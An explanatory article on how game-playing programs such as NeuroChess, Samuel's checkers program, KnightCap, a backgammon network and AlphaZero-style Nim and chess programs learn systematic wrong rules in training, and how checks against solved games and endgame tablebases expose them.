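# Learned misconceptions in game-playing systems: how they arise, how they are found and how they are corrected

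## What counts as a learned misconception in a game-playing program

The chess program NeuroChess brought its queen to the centre of the board in its first three moves and moved it away from an attack on the fourth. Thrun found in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995) that it played this way because it had learned in training that a central queen is good.

A learned misconception is a wrong rule about a recognisable kind of position, which a program picks up in training and then applies with confidence. Game-playing programs learn from records of expert games, from games against themselves or from the game's score, and any of these can teach them false rules along with many true ones. Games suit the study of such errors because their rules are exact and, for some games and some positions, people know the right answer.

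### The parts of a game-playing program

Since the 1950s, most programs for chess and similar games have combined a search function with an evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the search function as simulating how many human players look ahead, and the evaluation function as a rule that scores how good each board position is. Many newer programs add a policy, which gives each legal move a probability before any search.

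The evaluation function V takes a position s and returns a score V(s). The score is commonly an expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). A score of 0.5 could mean that a player will win half the games from that position and draw the rest, or win three quarters and lose one quarter. In older chess programs, people wrote the evaluation by hand as a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. In a learned evaluation function, often a neural network (a value network), training sets the weights.

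Search examines possible moves and replies before the program chooses a move. Classical chess programs use minimax, which assumes that each side will pick its best move and carries the score at the end of the best line back to the current position. The AlphaZero family uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds positions to a tree one at a time and favours moves that have a high policy probability, a good average score so far and few earlier visits. The number of visits, meaning positions examined, is the usual measure of search effort.

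A position has a raw evaluation, which comes straight from the network, and a searched one, which comes after the program looks ahead. The two can disagree, so it matters which one a study reports. *Diversifying AI* (2023) found that AlphaZero's network scored one drawn position from the Penrose set of chess puzzles as a win, and that search then lowered the score to the correct draw. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which looked for contradictions in the scores of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, by default used scores from a search of 400 positions.

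### How training sets the scores

For most positions nobody has a correct score to train on. Temporal-difference learning fills the gap with the program's own later estimates: it trains the score of a position towards the score of a later position in the same game. Thrun's version looks two half-moves ahead, one move by each side:

V(s_t) ← γ·V(s_{t+2})

s_t is the position after t half-moves, and the arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right. The last position gets the game's actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the score a little with every step back from the end. Thrun set it to 0.98 and reported that learning failed completely without it. Over many games, training carries the final results back to earlier and earlier positions. A position 40 half-moves before a win is 20 steps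 of two half-moves from the end, so its score would settle at 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, if that game were the only evidence.

AlphaZero does without the intermediate estimates and trains every position on the final result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that starts from random play and uses no human games:

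1. A neural network takes a position and returns a policy p (a probability for each move) and an expected result v.
2. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs a tree search of 800 simulations, guided by p and v, and the shares of visits that the moves receive form a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The rules of the game settle the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v comes closer to z and p comes closer to π.
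5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Step 4 minimizes (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second grows when the policy gives a low probability to moves that the search visited often, and the third penalizes large network parameters θ. In chess, the loop ran through 44 million games.

Under either method, the score is a forecast of results in the training games, not a proof about the position. If the players in those games regularly failed to punish a certain mistake, the results will not reflect it, so the score will not either.

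### Four tests

An error counts as a misconception here if it meets four conditions. It must be learned, meaning that it comes from parameters set during training and not from anything a programmer wrote. It must be systematic, recurring in the same direction across a class of positions C that a person can name. It must be confident, with a score well towards one end of the scale or a policy that puts most of its probability on one move. It must also be wrong when compared with a reference answer V*.

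The description of the class should not mention the error. For example, the class could be "positions with a queen in the centre before move four". Every program has some "positions that the program misjudges", so that description would not identify a particular misconception. How broad to make the class is a matter of judgement, and a bad choice can hide the fault. A queen in the centre may be well placed late in a game, so an average over all positions with a central queen mixes sound scores with unsound ones.

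The reference answer V*(s) is the correct value of the position, or the most reliable estimate available. Solved games have an exact answer for every position. Chess has endgame tablebases, which hold the true result of every position with few pieces on the board and were built by working backwards from finished games. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts these tables with ordinary chess engines, whose moves are strong but mostly not guaranteed to be correct. Outside the tables, a much deeper search usually has to stand in for V*. This is less reliable, especially if the deeper search uses the same evaluation function as the program being tested, because it can then inherit that function's errors.

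With C and V* in hand, the size of the error is the mean difference over the class:

error(C) = mean of V(s) − V*(s) over all positions s in C

Take three invented positions in which White's queen has reached the centre by move three, with all scores from White's side.

| Position | V(s) | V*(s) | V(s) − V*(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black can only chase the queen home | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Black gains time but no material | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
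| Black traps the queen | +0.8 | −1 | +1.8 |

The mean difference is +1.0, the distance between a draw and a win. If the differences had been +0.9, −0.8 and −0.1, the mean would be zero. The program would still have misjudged two of the three positions, but central queens would not be the cause.

The direction of the errors also matters for search. Silver and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo tree search averages over the spurious errors a neural network introduces, so they tend to cancel across a large tree. This works only if some evaluations are too high and others too low. If most of the tree consists of positions in C and the network overrates all of them by about 1.0, the average is also too high by about 1.0.

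The error on C means little without the error on positions outside C, because a program that overrates every position by 0.3 will also show an error of 0.3 on C. In addition, V forecasts games between imperfect players, while V* assumes perfect play. A score of +0.3 in a drawn position may be an accurate forecast if one side's task is much harder in practice. A modest gap between V and V* is therefore poor evidence of a misconception, but a score of +0.8 in a lost position is good evidence.

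### Errors of other kinds

A program can be wrong about a class of positions because it has learned nothing about them. Thrun met an extreme case. The constant function V(s) = 0 satisfies the temporal-difference rule at every position except the last one of a game, so training tended towards an evaluation that was nearly flat, and he had to multiply the learning rate for final positions by 20 to get away from it. On a class of won positions a flat evaluation has an error of −1, as large as the one in the table. It fails the test of confidence, because it does not rank one position above another. (A single number cannot separate "certainly a draw" from "no idea"; a program that gives win, draw and loss their own probabilities can.)

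Search may also stop too early. NeuroChess often failed to finish short endgames in which it was ahead, which Thrun attributed to its short planning horizon. Allowing more search and seeing whether the move changes is a natural test, but a case in *Chess AI* (2021) shows how it can mislead. Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate even after examining 60 million positions. Its policy had given the first move of the mate a probability of 7.4% and a rival move 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went to the rival. Extra search helps slowly when most of it goes to other moves. One puzzle can't show that a program misjudges a whole class of positions, but if the policy underrated the right move in most positions of that type, the fault would lie in what it had learned, even if it looked like a shortage of search.

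The policy can be wrong even when the evaluation is right. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network favour the correct move but the final policy favours another. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the same network's evaluation gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's move. A report of a misconception should therefore specify whether it is in the raw evaluation, the policy, or the move chosen after search.

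Researchers need to rule out programming bugs before attributing a program's errors to its training. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) does this for Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The paper's AlphaZero-style program made errors on rectangular boards, but on two square boards, with the same code, it matched the exact solution on every turn where a winning move existed. A bug in the move encoding or the solver would probably have caused errors on the square boards too.

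Learned errors are harder to distinguish from programming errors when the fault lies in the design of the training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose developers had left the late part of very long games out of the main training data so that noisy positions wouldn't dominate it. They had also cut the search in that part of the game, which saved computing time. The program then often failed to convert won endgames before reaching a cap on game length. The additional capped games produced more unreliable training targets, which made its endgame play even worse. Although a human decision caused the error, it was still learned, because the code did what its developers intended and the bad estimates were in the network's parameters. The program's scores would have to be checked to determine whether the error was also confident.

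Finally, a program may play well towards a goal other than the one it is judged by. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) counted a Go move as an error if it lost more than 3 points, and found that AI players erred more than four times as often as human professionals. But these programs maximise the probability of winning, and a player who is well ahead can give up points to make the win safer. Another part of the excess came from programs that played on in hopeless games, where a human would have resigned. V* therefore has to measure what the training rewarded. If the training rewarded the wrong thing, the program has a different problem from a misconception.

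### Rules without beliefs

The word "misconception" here describes a program's evaluations and moves, without assuming that the program holds beliefs as a person does. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses a remark that Daniel Dennett heard from a chess programmer about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Cummins accepts that the remark is useful for predicting play but resists the claim that the program has this belief. A program can execute a rule without representing it anywhere. In his account, the rule would count as a belief only if the program could use it as a premise in reasoning and evidence could correct it.

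He also imagines a program with no rule about queens. Its tactics for controlling the centre are poor, and when good opponents exploit them, it has to bring its queen out early to protect its knights. Its opening moves would look the same as those of a program that gives central queens a high score, so an observer cannot tell from the moves alone which rule a program has learned, or whether it has learned one.

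### Why strong programs still have them

High average strength does not rule out a misconception, because the misconception may affect too few games to lower the average noticeably. Suppose a program scores 90% against its usual opponents, and a misconception makes it lose every game in which the class C comes up, which is one game in a thousand. Its score falls to 89.91%. On the Elo scale, where a rating lead of d points predicts a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), the drop is less than 2 points. Luck can easily shift the score of a 1,000-game match by several times as much.

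Rare positions also carry little weight in training. Each of AlphaZero's updates averages the error over 4,096 positions. If C accounts for one position in 100,000, only about one update in 24 includes an example. Even if the program completely misjudges every such position (v = 1 where z = −1, a squared error of 4), this adds only 0.00004 to the average error. The program can reduce that average far more by getting slightly better at common positions.

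These calculations assume that C stays rare, but an opponent who knows about the fault can make C come up more often. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a player that draws the Go program KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

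## How training signals teach wrong rules: the early programs

The early learning programs were small, and their builders could often say which part of the training had caused a mistake. They seldom tested these explanations, so much of the evidence is the builders' own judgement, sometimes backed by a change that made the mistake go away.

### Expert games without the reasons behind them

Thrun wanted NeuroChess to learn from the results of games, but it could learn very little from most chess positions. If one side is ahead by a queen and a rook, for example, the result is hardly in doubt. He therefore began each training game with a random number of moves from a database of grandmaster games and let the program finish the game against itself. In the version that brought its queen out early, about 90% of the training positions came from expert play.

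The program received each position as 175 hand-designed features. One neural network, the chess model M, learned from 120,000 expert games to predict what the features would be two half-moves later. A separate network, V, learned to score positions with the temporal-difference rule. Thrun also used M to estimate how much each feature mattered, by giving V a target slope as well as a target score:

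slope of V at s_t ≈ γ × (slope of V at s_{t+2}) × (slope of M at s_t)

The slope of V is how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly, and the slope of M is how much the predicted features two half-moves later change. If a feature tends to persist and has value later in the game, the formula gives it value now.

In the game Thrun printed, NeuroChess played White and opened with 1.e3, 2.Qf3 and 3.Qd5. Black's knights attacked the queen on moves 2 and 5. Thrun's commentary puts the queen's escape at move 4, but in the printed moves it stays on d5 until move 6. NeuroChess still won, after promoting a pawn on move 63.

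Thrun explained the early queen moves in a footnote. Grandmasters usually move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so a central queen was correlated with winning in the database. The program learned this correlation without learning that the queen had to be safe. The early queen moves disappeared when Thrun increased the share of self-play, but training took drastically longer because the program had to search for every move it played itself.

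Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a player with a central queen wins 60% of games if the queen is safe and 10% if it isn't. Experts tend to move the queen to the center only when it will be safe there, so their central queens are safe 95% of the time, while the program's are safe only 20% of the time.

| Whose games | Calculation | Wins with a central queen |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% | 57.5% |
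| The program's own | 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 10% | 20% |

If players win half of their games overall, a central queen looks like an advantage of 7.5 percentage points in the expert games but is a disadvantage of 30 points in the program's games. This is an example of confounding, because the queen's safety influences both the expert's decision to centralise it and the result. A program that uses only the queen's square attributes the whole effect to the square.

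If a share m of the central-queen examples comes from the program's own games, the average becomes 57.5 − 37.5m percent. With m at one tenth, it is still 53.75%, so the program would keep centralising its queen. The average falls below 50% once m passes one fifth, so more self-play could remove the habit. But the program still wouldn't have learned when a central queen is good, because it would give every central queen the same rating. At one fifth, that rating would be 50%, which is 10 points too low for the safe ones and 40 points too high for the others.

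For that, the network needs an input that distinguishes safe queens from exposed ones. The network in the printed game had no hidden units, the intermediate units that let a network combine its inputs, so each feature contributed to the score separately. Such a network can add points for a central queen and deduct points for an attacked one, but it can't make the value of the centre depend on the queen's safety unless a feature already combines the two. Thrun did not list the 175 features, but he warned that they described the board incompletely.

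The chess model may have made the error worse, though Thrun did not test this. It had learned only from expert games, in which a central queen usually survives the next few moves, so it would probably have predicted that a queen NeuroChess had put in danger would survive too.

He gave no figures for the correlation in the database or for the amount of self-play that removed the error. He also blamed the program's general weakness in openings on temporal-difference learning, which reaches the opening last. That would explain aimless opening moves, but not a consistent preference for a queen in the center. The footnote's explanation also fits better with the fact that the effect disappeared with more self-play.

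Jay Scott reported on his web page *NeuroChess* (2000) that learning from self-play alone failed and that a mixture of self-play and expert games worked best. He had seen half a chapter of Thrun's thesis before publication. Nobody had tried training NeuroChess against other opponents.

NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games, or about 13%, against the program GNU-Chess when both searched to depth 2. Without the chess model, it won 239. These results don't show how much the queen error weakened its play, because the games came from a version with 80 hidden units and a different set of features, and Thrun did not report results separately for different amounts of self-play.

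The former world champion Garry Kasparov tells a similar story in his book *Deep Thinking*, about a program that Donald Michie and colleagues built in the 1980s. It had learned from master games and gave away its queen, supposedly because masters who sacrifice a queen usually win. The mechanism would be the same as in NeuroChess, but Kasparov's account is second-hand and deserves much less weight than that of Thrun, who built his program and printed the game.

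### A score that can drift away from winning

Records of expert games at least include the result, but in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) adjusted his program's evaluation with a signal that did not include who won.

The evaluation was a weighted sum of 16 terms, such as measures of mobility or position, which the program chose from a list of 38. Samuel added a term for piece advantage, whose weight the program could not change. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won or was ahead at the end, Beta copied Alpha's weights, and if Beta won or was ahead, Alpha received a black mark.

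Alpha learned from a difference that Samuel called delta:

delta = searched score of the current position − saved score from Alpha's previous move

If delta was positive, the earlier score had presumably been too low, so the program increased the weight of terms that had raised it and reduced the weight of terms that had lowered it. A negative delta had the opposite effect. The idea was that a good evaluation should already match the score found a few moves later.

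An evaluation can meet that standard and still be useless. Samuel noted in a footnote that the program might keep only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Delta would then always be zero, so training would correct nothing. Samuel relied on the fixed piece-advantage term to rule out such solutions. The nearly flat evaluation that Thrun had to avoid in NeuroChess was a similar problem.

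That term ties the evaluation to material, which is a good guide to winning but not the same as winning. Samuel noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at doing so. The program could not detect that this aim was wrong, because the aim was built into every comparison it made.

Alpha sometimes got stuck. When it had collected a set number of black marks, usually three, the program set the largest of Alpha's adjustable weights to zero. This was a drastic step because one overrated term could dominate the evaluation. For each term, the program kept a correlation that measured how often the sign of the term's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. If one term's correlation was three times another's, its weight was 2³, or eight, times as large.

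Samuel thought of learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lower peaks. On a lower peak, any small change in the weights makes the program play worse, even though a much better set exists elsewhere. Removing the largest weight forces the program off that peak.

His footnote about unchanging terms suggests another explanation. Alpha's scores may have become consistent with each other while losing their connection to winning. If so, the reset would have helped by removing the term most responsible. Samuel came close to describing this problem when he worried that Alpha might gain an early advantage and win even though its evaluation degenerated during the rest of the game, and that Beta would then adopt its weights. He changed the rule so that Beta adopted the weights only after Alpha had won a majority of games.

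If the program was stuck on a lower peak, small changes to any of the weights should have made it lose more games. If the evaluation had drifted, delta should have stayed small while results got worse. Samuel's account of the reset includes no figures on either, so it is unclear why the reset helped. It is also unclear whether the evaluation contained a misconception in the sense used here, because he did not identify a class of positions that the stuck program misjudged.

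The weights were unstable during the first 28 test games. At least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with the opposite sign, so the program rewarded what it had earlier penalised. Alpha won 16 of the games and lost 12, including five of the last seven.

Samuel traced part of this to terms that became dominant on too little evidence. After a single move, a new term's correlation with delta is always perfect, either positive or negative. He had already guarded against this by treating each new term as if the program had used it 16 times with no correlation. He now also introduced new terms less often, one every 32 moves instead of one every eight.

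The program also credited the wrong positions. Because it ignored small values of delta, it mostly learned from positions just before a spectacular gain and skipped the quiet moves that had prepared it. To address this, Samuel had the program keep the earlier position in memory until delta became large enough, then correct that position's score. He conceded that the credit could now go to a position too early in the sequence.

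With these and other changes, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six, and its weights were much steadier. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. Beta took over Alpha's weights less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the handover in some games.

Samuel also partly addressed the problem of the central queen by letting the program combine terms. For any two simple terms A and B, it could use a new term that was 1 only when both were high, or only when A was high and B low, and so on. In chess, one such term could stand for "queen in the centre and safe". But 27 simple terms make 351 pairs, and four combinations per pair give 1,404 new terms. The program could try only a small fraction of them at a time.

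### What opponents fail to teach

Bad play by opponents often misled Samuel's program. When an opponent blundered, Alpha's score rose and delta was positive, so the program raised the weights of whatever terms had favoured the earlier position, as if it had underrated that position. Samuel reduced the damage by having the program make smaller corrections after a positive delta than after a negative one.

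Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2001), in *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, met the same problem with their chess program KnightCap. They compared the scores of successive positions in a game:

d_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The chess program KnightCap learned from the differences between its scores for successive positions. Each score came from the end of the best line that the search had found from that position. The researchers kept every negative difference, because a falling score could mean that KnightCap had made a mistake. They set positive differences to zero unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move. Suppose its score jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 because the opponent unexpectedly leaves a rook undefended. Without this rule, training would raise the score of the earlier position, and KnightCap would learn to aim for positions that are good only if the opponent blunders.

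The rule could also prevent KnightCap from correcting a real mistake. If it had underrated a position and the opponent then played a reasonable but unexpected move, it would learn nothing from the rise in its score. In a later experiment, Baxter and his colleagues applied the rule only when the opponent had a lower rating than KnightCap, because they considered predicting a stronger player's blunders a useful skill.

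KnightCap learned by playing people and other programs on the Free Internet Chess Server. At the start, all of its weights were zero except the values of the pieces. Over three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650, the level of a fair club player, to 2150, the level of a master. The standard deviation of the ratings was about 50 points. Two repetitions reached a similar level, though one took nearly twice as many games.

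The researchers then trained a copy from the same starting weights entirely by self-play, for 600 games. The copy scored 11% in a 100-game match against the version trained online, which corresponds to a difference of about 360 Elo points.

Baxter and colleagues attribute this mainly to the positions each version encountered. A program that always makes the same move in the same position tends to play similar games against itself. Those games may expose errors in how it evaluates some positions, but these may not be the positions that matter against other players. A stronger opponent can force KnightCap into positions that it wrongly rates as good, and KnightCap then trains on the lost game.

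Self-play had worked very well in backgammon. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned from several hundred thousand games against itself and could compete with the best human players. The dice varied its games regardless of how it chose its moves, and TD-Gammon also played much faster than a chess program. Baxter and colleagues noted that attempts to repeat this success in chess, Othello and Go were disappointing. They cited, among others, the Go network that Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1994.

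The 11% score is good evidence that self-play produced a weaker KnightCap. It is much weaker evidence that self-play taught it false rules, because a program can also lose by having learned too little. The researchers did not report which kinds of positions the self-play version misjudged. The online version had other advantages as well: its opponents became stronger as its rating rose, because players on the server preferred opponents of about their own strength. (Modern Go programs trained by self-play on a far larger scale also have gaps in the positions they know, and these are easier to pin down.)

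A program can also learn wrong values when its opponents are too strong. Baxter and colleagues pointed out that a chess program that looked only one move ahead would learn to value all positions as lost, because it would lose most of its games against reasonable players. Those values would predict its results accurately but would not help it choose a move. KnightCap avoided this problem because its deep search let it win some games from the start.

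The starting weights mattered too. When the researchers set every feature's weight to the value of a pawn, KnightCap began at a rating of about 1250. In the best of three attempts, it reached only about 1550 after more than 1,000 games. Some important features also came up too rarely for KnightCap to learn their value quickly. One was the "unstoppable pawn", which the opponent can no longer prevent from becoming a queen. People who set the weights by hand gave it a very high value, but it seldom appeared at the end of the search lines from which KnightCap learned.

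Opponents found such gaps in Samuel's later checkers program, which replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored combinations of features. The program seemed promising at first, but in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), an unpublished draft, Samuel admitted that even players below master level led it into lines where it played very badly. He stopped working on it because he could not see how to fix this at the time and was under pressure from other work.

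Looking back, he blamed the learning methods. The program had learned from book games by adjusting itself to agree with strong players' moves, but it was never given the reasons for those moves. It had to credit or blame all of its features more or less indiscriminately, relying on the errors to average out. Thrun later had a similar problem with the queen, because the game records contained the grandmasters' moves but did not explain why their queens were safe.

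### Rare situations and hand-made examples

Before TD-Gammon, Tesauro and Sejnowski gave a network more direct instruction, as described in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1988). The network did not learn from results. Tesauro, a strong player, scored some of the possible moves in 3,202 positions, each with a roll of the dice, from −100 for the worst to +100 for the best. The network learned to reproduce his scores.

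Tesauro, the expert, could not score every move, and leaving out all the unscored ones would have kept some kinds of moves out of training altogether. The researchers therefore left out most of them and gave the rest random scores between −65 and +35, since a move he had not scored was more likely to be bad than good. These scores average −15, so if Tesauro had overlooked a good move, training would on average have treated it as slightly bad.

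A collection of positions from ordinary games made a poor training set. Some principles of play came up often, and the network "overlearned" them, but it did not learn the rarely used ones at all. More positions of the same kind might not have helped. A network trained on half the collection won about 58% of its games against the commercial program Gammontool, and the same design trained on all of it won 57%, with a margin of error of 5 points. Tesauro and Sejnowski concluded that they had to choose the examples deliberately, removing some of the common situations and designing new examples of the rare ones.

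Better examples could not correct every error. After training, the network tended to pile up pieces on certain points, as the spaces on a backgammon board are called. A player "makes" a point by placing two pieces on it, which stops the opponent from landing there. One point near White's home is especially valuable to make. A third or fourth piece on a point adds much less and could instead help make another.

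Tesauro and Sejnowski traced the error to a single input. It switched on whenever a move changed the number of pieces on a point and left at least two there, so it covered both making a new point and adding a piece to an existing one. Moves that made the valuable point had high scores in the training data, so the input acquired a large positive weight. When the network considered adding another piece to that point, the input switched on and the move received the same bonus.

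This resembles the central queen, because one signal covers a good case and a bad one, but the remedy differs. NeuroChess had seen too few exposed queens, so examples from its own games could help. The backgammon network had suitable examples, according to its developers, but its inputs did not separate the two cases clearly enough. The developers gave each case its own input and retrained the network. The piling up stopped and the network played significantly better.

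This error has the clearest explanation of any in these early programs. The researchers could identify the kind of move, the input behind it and why that input had a large weight, and the error went away when they changed the inputs. But the new scheme also distinguished other kinds of moves, such as leaving a point or reducing the number of pieces on it, and those distinctions may account for some of the improvement in overall play.

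The network still made other mistakes. Tesauro lost a 20-game match to a later version by 11 games to 9, but when he analysed the moves, the network's play looked weaker than the score suggested. It had made at least one serious blunder in nine of the games and had won five of those through lucky dice. He and Sejnowski would have expected it to win only one or two of the nine. With its six wins in the other 11 games, that would make seven or eight wins out of 20, or 35–40%.

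The blunders fell into clear categories, and the researchers believed they understood why the network made each kind. They thought a reasonable number of hand-made examples would probably correct many of them. They were less hopeful about subtler mistakes, such as those involving timing, which means judging how long a player can wait before having to break up a good position. They expected that correcting these would require either an impractically large number of examples or a major change in the inputs or the training method.

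They planned to keep adding hand-made examples and changing the inputs until the most serious errors were gone. They predicted that the network would then win 65% of its games against Gammontool, up from nearly 60%, and 45% against human experts. The paper does not compare the network before and after a set of corrective examples was added, so it does not show that the examples would have removed a blunder, or that they would have left the rest of the network's play intact.

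Any such comparison could also have missed any mistakes in Tesauro's own judgment, because he had scored the training moves and the test positions and had decided which moves in the match were blunders. If he had held a mistaken view about some type of position, the network would have learned it from him, and the test would have counted it as correct.

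## Checking a program against known correct play

Players of awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, assumed that the programs Marvin and Softwari were almost perfect until Romein and Bal solved the game in 2002. Husna and Müller (2025) report in *Analysing KataGo* that the two programs turned out to have chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. Matches between them could not have revealed this, because each program's opponent also had faults.

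A check against correct play has four steps:

1. Choose a class of positions.
2. Obtain a reference answer for each position, including which moves preserve the best possible result.
3. Record the policy's most probable move, the raw evaluation and the move chosen after search, and compare each with the reference answer.
4. Group the errors by type, and compare the error rate inside each group with the rate outside it.

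It also helps to know how well a trivial program would do on the same positions. If 90% of them are wins, a program that always predicts a win is right 90% of the time, so an evaluation with the same accuracy has learned little.

### Nim, where the answer is a sum

Nim has a complete solution that people can work out by hand. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winning moves, write each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. This is a start with seven heaps:

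| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Nim, a player can force a win by leaving an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another. The opponent must then change one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make every column even again. An empty board has only even columns, so the opponent can never clear it, and the player takes the last counter.

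Here each of the four columns has an odd number of 1s, so the sum is 1111, or 15. To win, the player has to flip all four digits of one heap, which means reducing 9 (1001) to 6 (0110), 11 to 4, or 13 to 2. Flipping the digits of a smaller heap would make it grow, which the rules forbid, so only three of the 49 legal first moves win.

In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this start and on smaller ones with five heaps (1 to 9 counters) and six heaps (1 to 11). The network took each heap as input in the form of a string, with ones for counters still present and zeros for counters removed, and produced a policy and an evaluation. The search ran 50 simulations per move on five heaps, 60 on six and 100 on seven.

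The researchers counted an evaluation as correct if it was positive in a won position and negative in a lost one. They tested every five-heap position, and 10,000 random positions from each larger game. The last column below follows from the rules of Nim.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Evaluation correct | Correct if the answer is always "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
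| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Most Nim positions are won for the player to move, so always answering "win" would match the network's 90% on five heaps and easily beat its 50% on seven, unless the random sample had an unusual share of lost positions. Zhou and Riis nevertheless present the 90% as a success and the 50% as random guessing. Self-play training probably kept the network from learning that most positions are won. The winner and the loser of a self-play game take turns, so about half of the positions are labelled "loss", even though very few of them are lost against perfect play.

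The policy also got worse as the number of heaps grew. With five heaps, its most probable move was a winning one much more often than a random move was, but with seven heaps this was so only about as often as for a random move.

At the seven-heap start, the policy gave nearly the same probability to every move and the evaluation scored every resulting position close to zero. Search did not help. After more than four million simulations, 11→4 had received 1.15% of the visits and 13→2 had received 0.65%, when an even split would give each move about 2%. (The paper lists 9→2 as the remaining winning move, but this leaves a sum of 4 and loses. It gives no search figures for the correct move, 9→6.)

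The program could not distinguish between the moves, which is ignorance rather than a misconception. A misconception would have led it to prefer a wrong move or give a wrong verdict with confidence.

Zhou and Riis found a confident error in the five-heap game. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is 9→2. The policy put 97.4% of its probability on 9→1, after which the opponent wins by taking the whole heap of three. The evaluation correctly scored 9→1 at −0.99, but the search didn't find the winning move. The paper's percentages imply that 9→2 received one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in four million. The search keeps returning to moves that score well, so the evaluation probably misjudged the position after 9→2. If so, the program rated a winning position as almost certainly lost.

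However, one position is not enough to identify a class of errors, and the paper does not group the program's errors. A tester could, for example, check whether the policy makes the same kind of mistake in other positions with two equal heaps.

Zhou and Riis think that the network struggled because winning at Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. They ran two further experiments with five heaps. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and score for each position. The table reached about 80% accuracy, and its policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps, so that the best strategy was to remove one counter at a time. The original network learned this within ten rounds of training.

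These results make a bug or a broken training loop unlikely. They are less informative about the collapse on seven heaps, where a table would need to cover 168 times as many positions. The researchers also tried only one main network design and did not claim to prove that others would fail.

Networks can represent the rule for correct play in Nim. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on the game for a network built as a circuit, without a lookup table. Although the problem has been called a "representational bottleneck", the difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning the rule from games.

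Performance also depends on the network's input. *NIM*, a Queen Mary University of London web page on Riis's later work, compares a network given only the current position, which stays near chance, with one also given the previous position. If the columns were even before the opponent moved, the second network only has to cancel the change in one heap, not add up all the heaps.

Zhou and Riis argue that chess programs have a related weakness. They say Leela Chess Zero plays poorly in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving, and in other positions that depend on who runs out of useful moves first. In a pawn ending they built to imitate Nim, Leela's policy gave a losing move a probability of 50.4%, but its evaluation rated the winning move higher, and the search corrected the choice after examining three positions. They also cite a position from a real game in which Leela missed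 a forced checkmate after examining more than a million positions.

A few selected positions can't show how often this happens. Queen Mary University of London's announcement, *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, makes the more modest claim that such results "help map where today's methods can struggle".

### Endgames in chess and Go

Zugzwang is common in chess endgames, for which tablebases give exact answers. A program builds a tablebase by retrograde analysis, which starts by marking every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. As Plaat notes, the correct moves can look artificial and counter-intuitive, so tablebases can expose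 mistakes that a human expert would share.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela on all the three-piece and four-piece positions they considered nontrivial, counting the kings. They included only positions in which the choice of move could change the result. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. These are the results for the four-piece endgames with a strong network from 2021:

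| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes after 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
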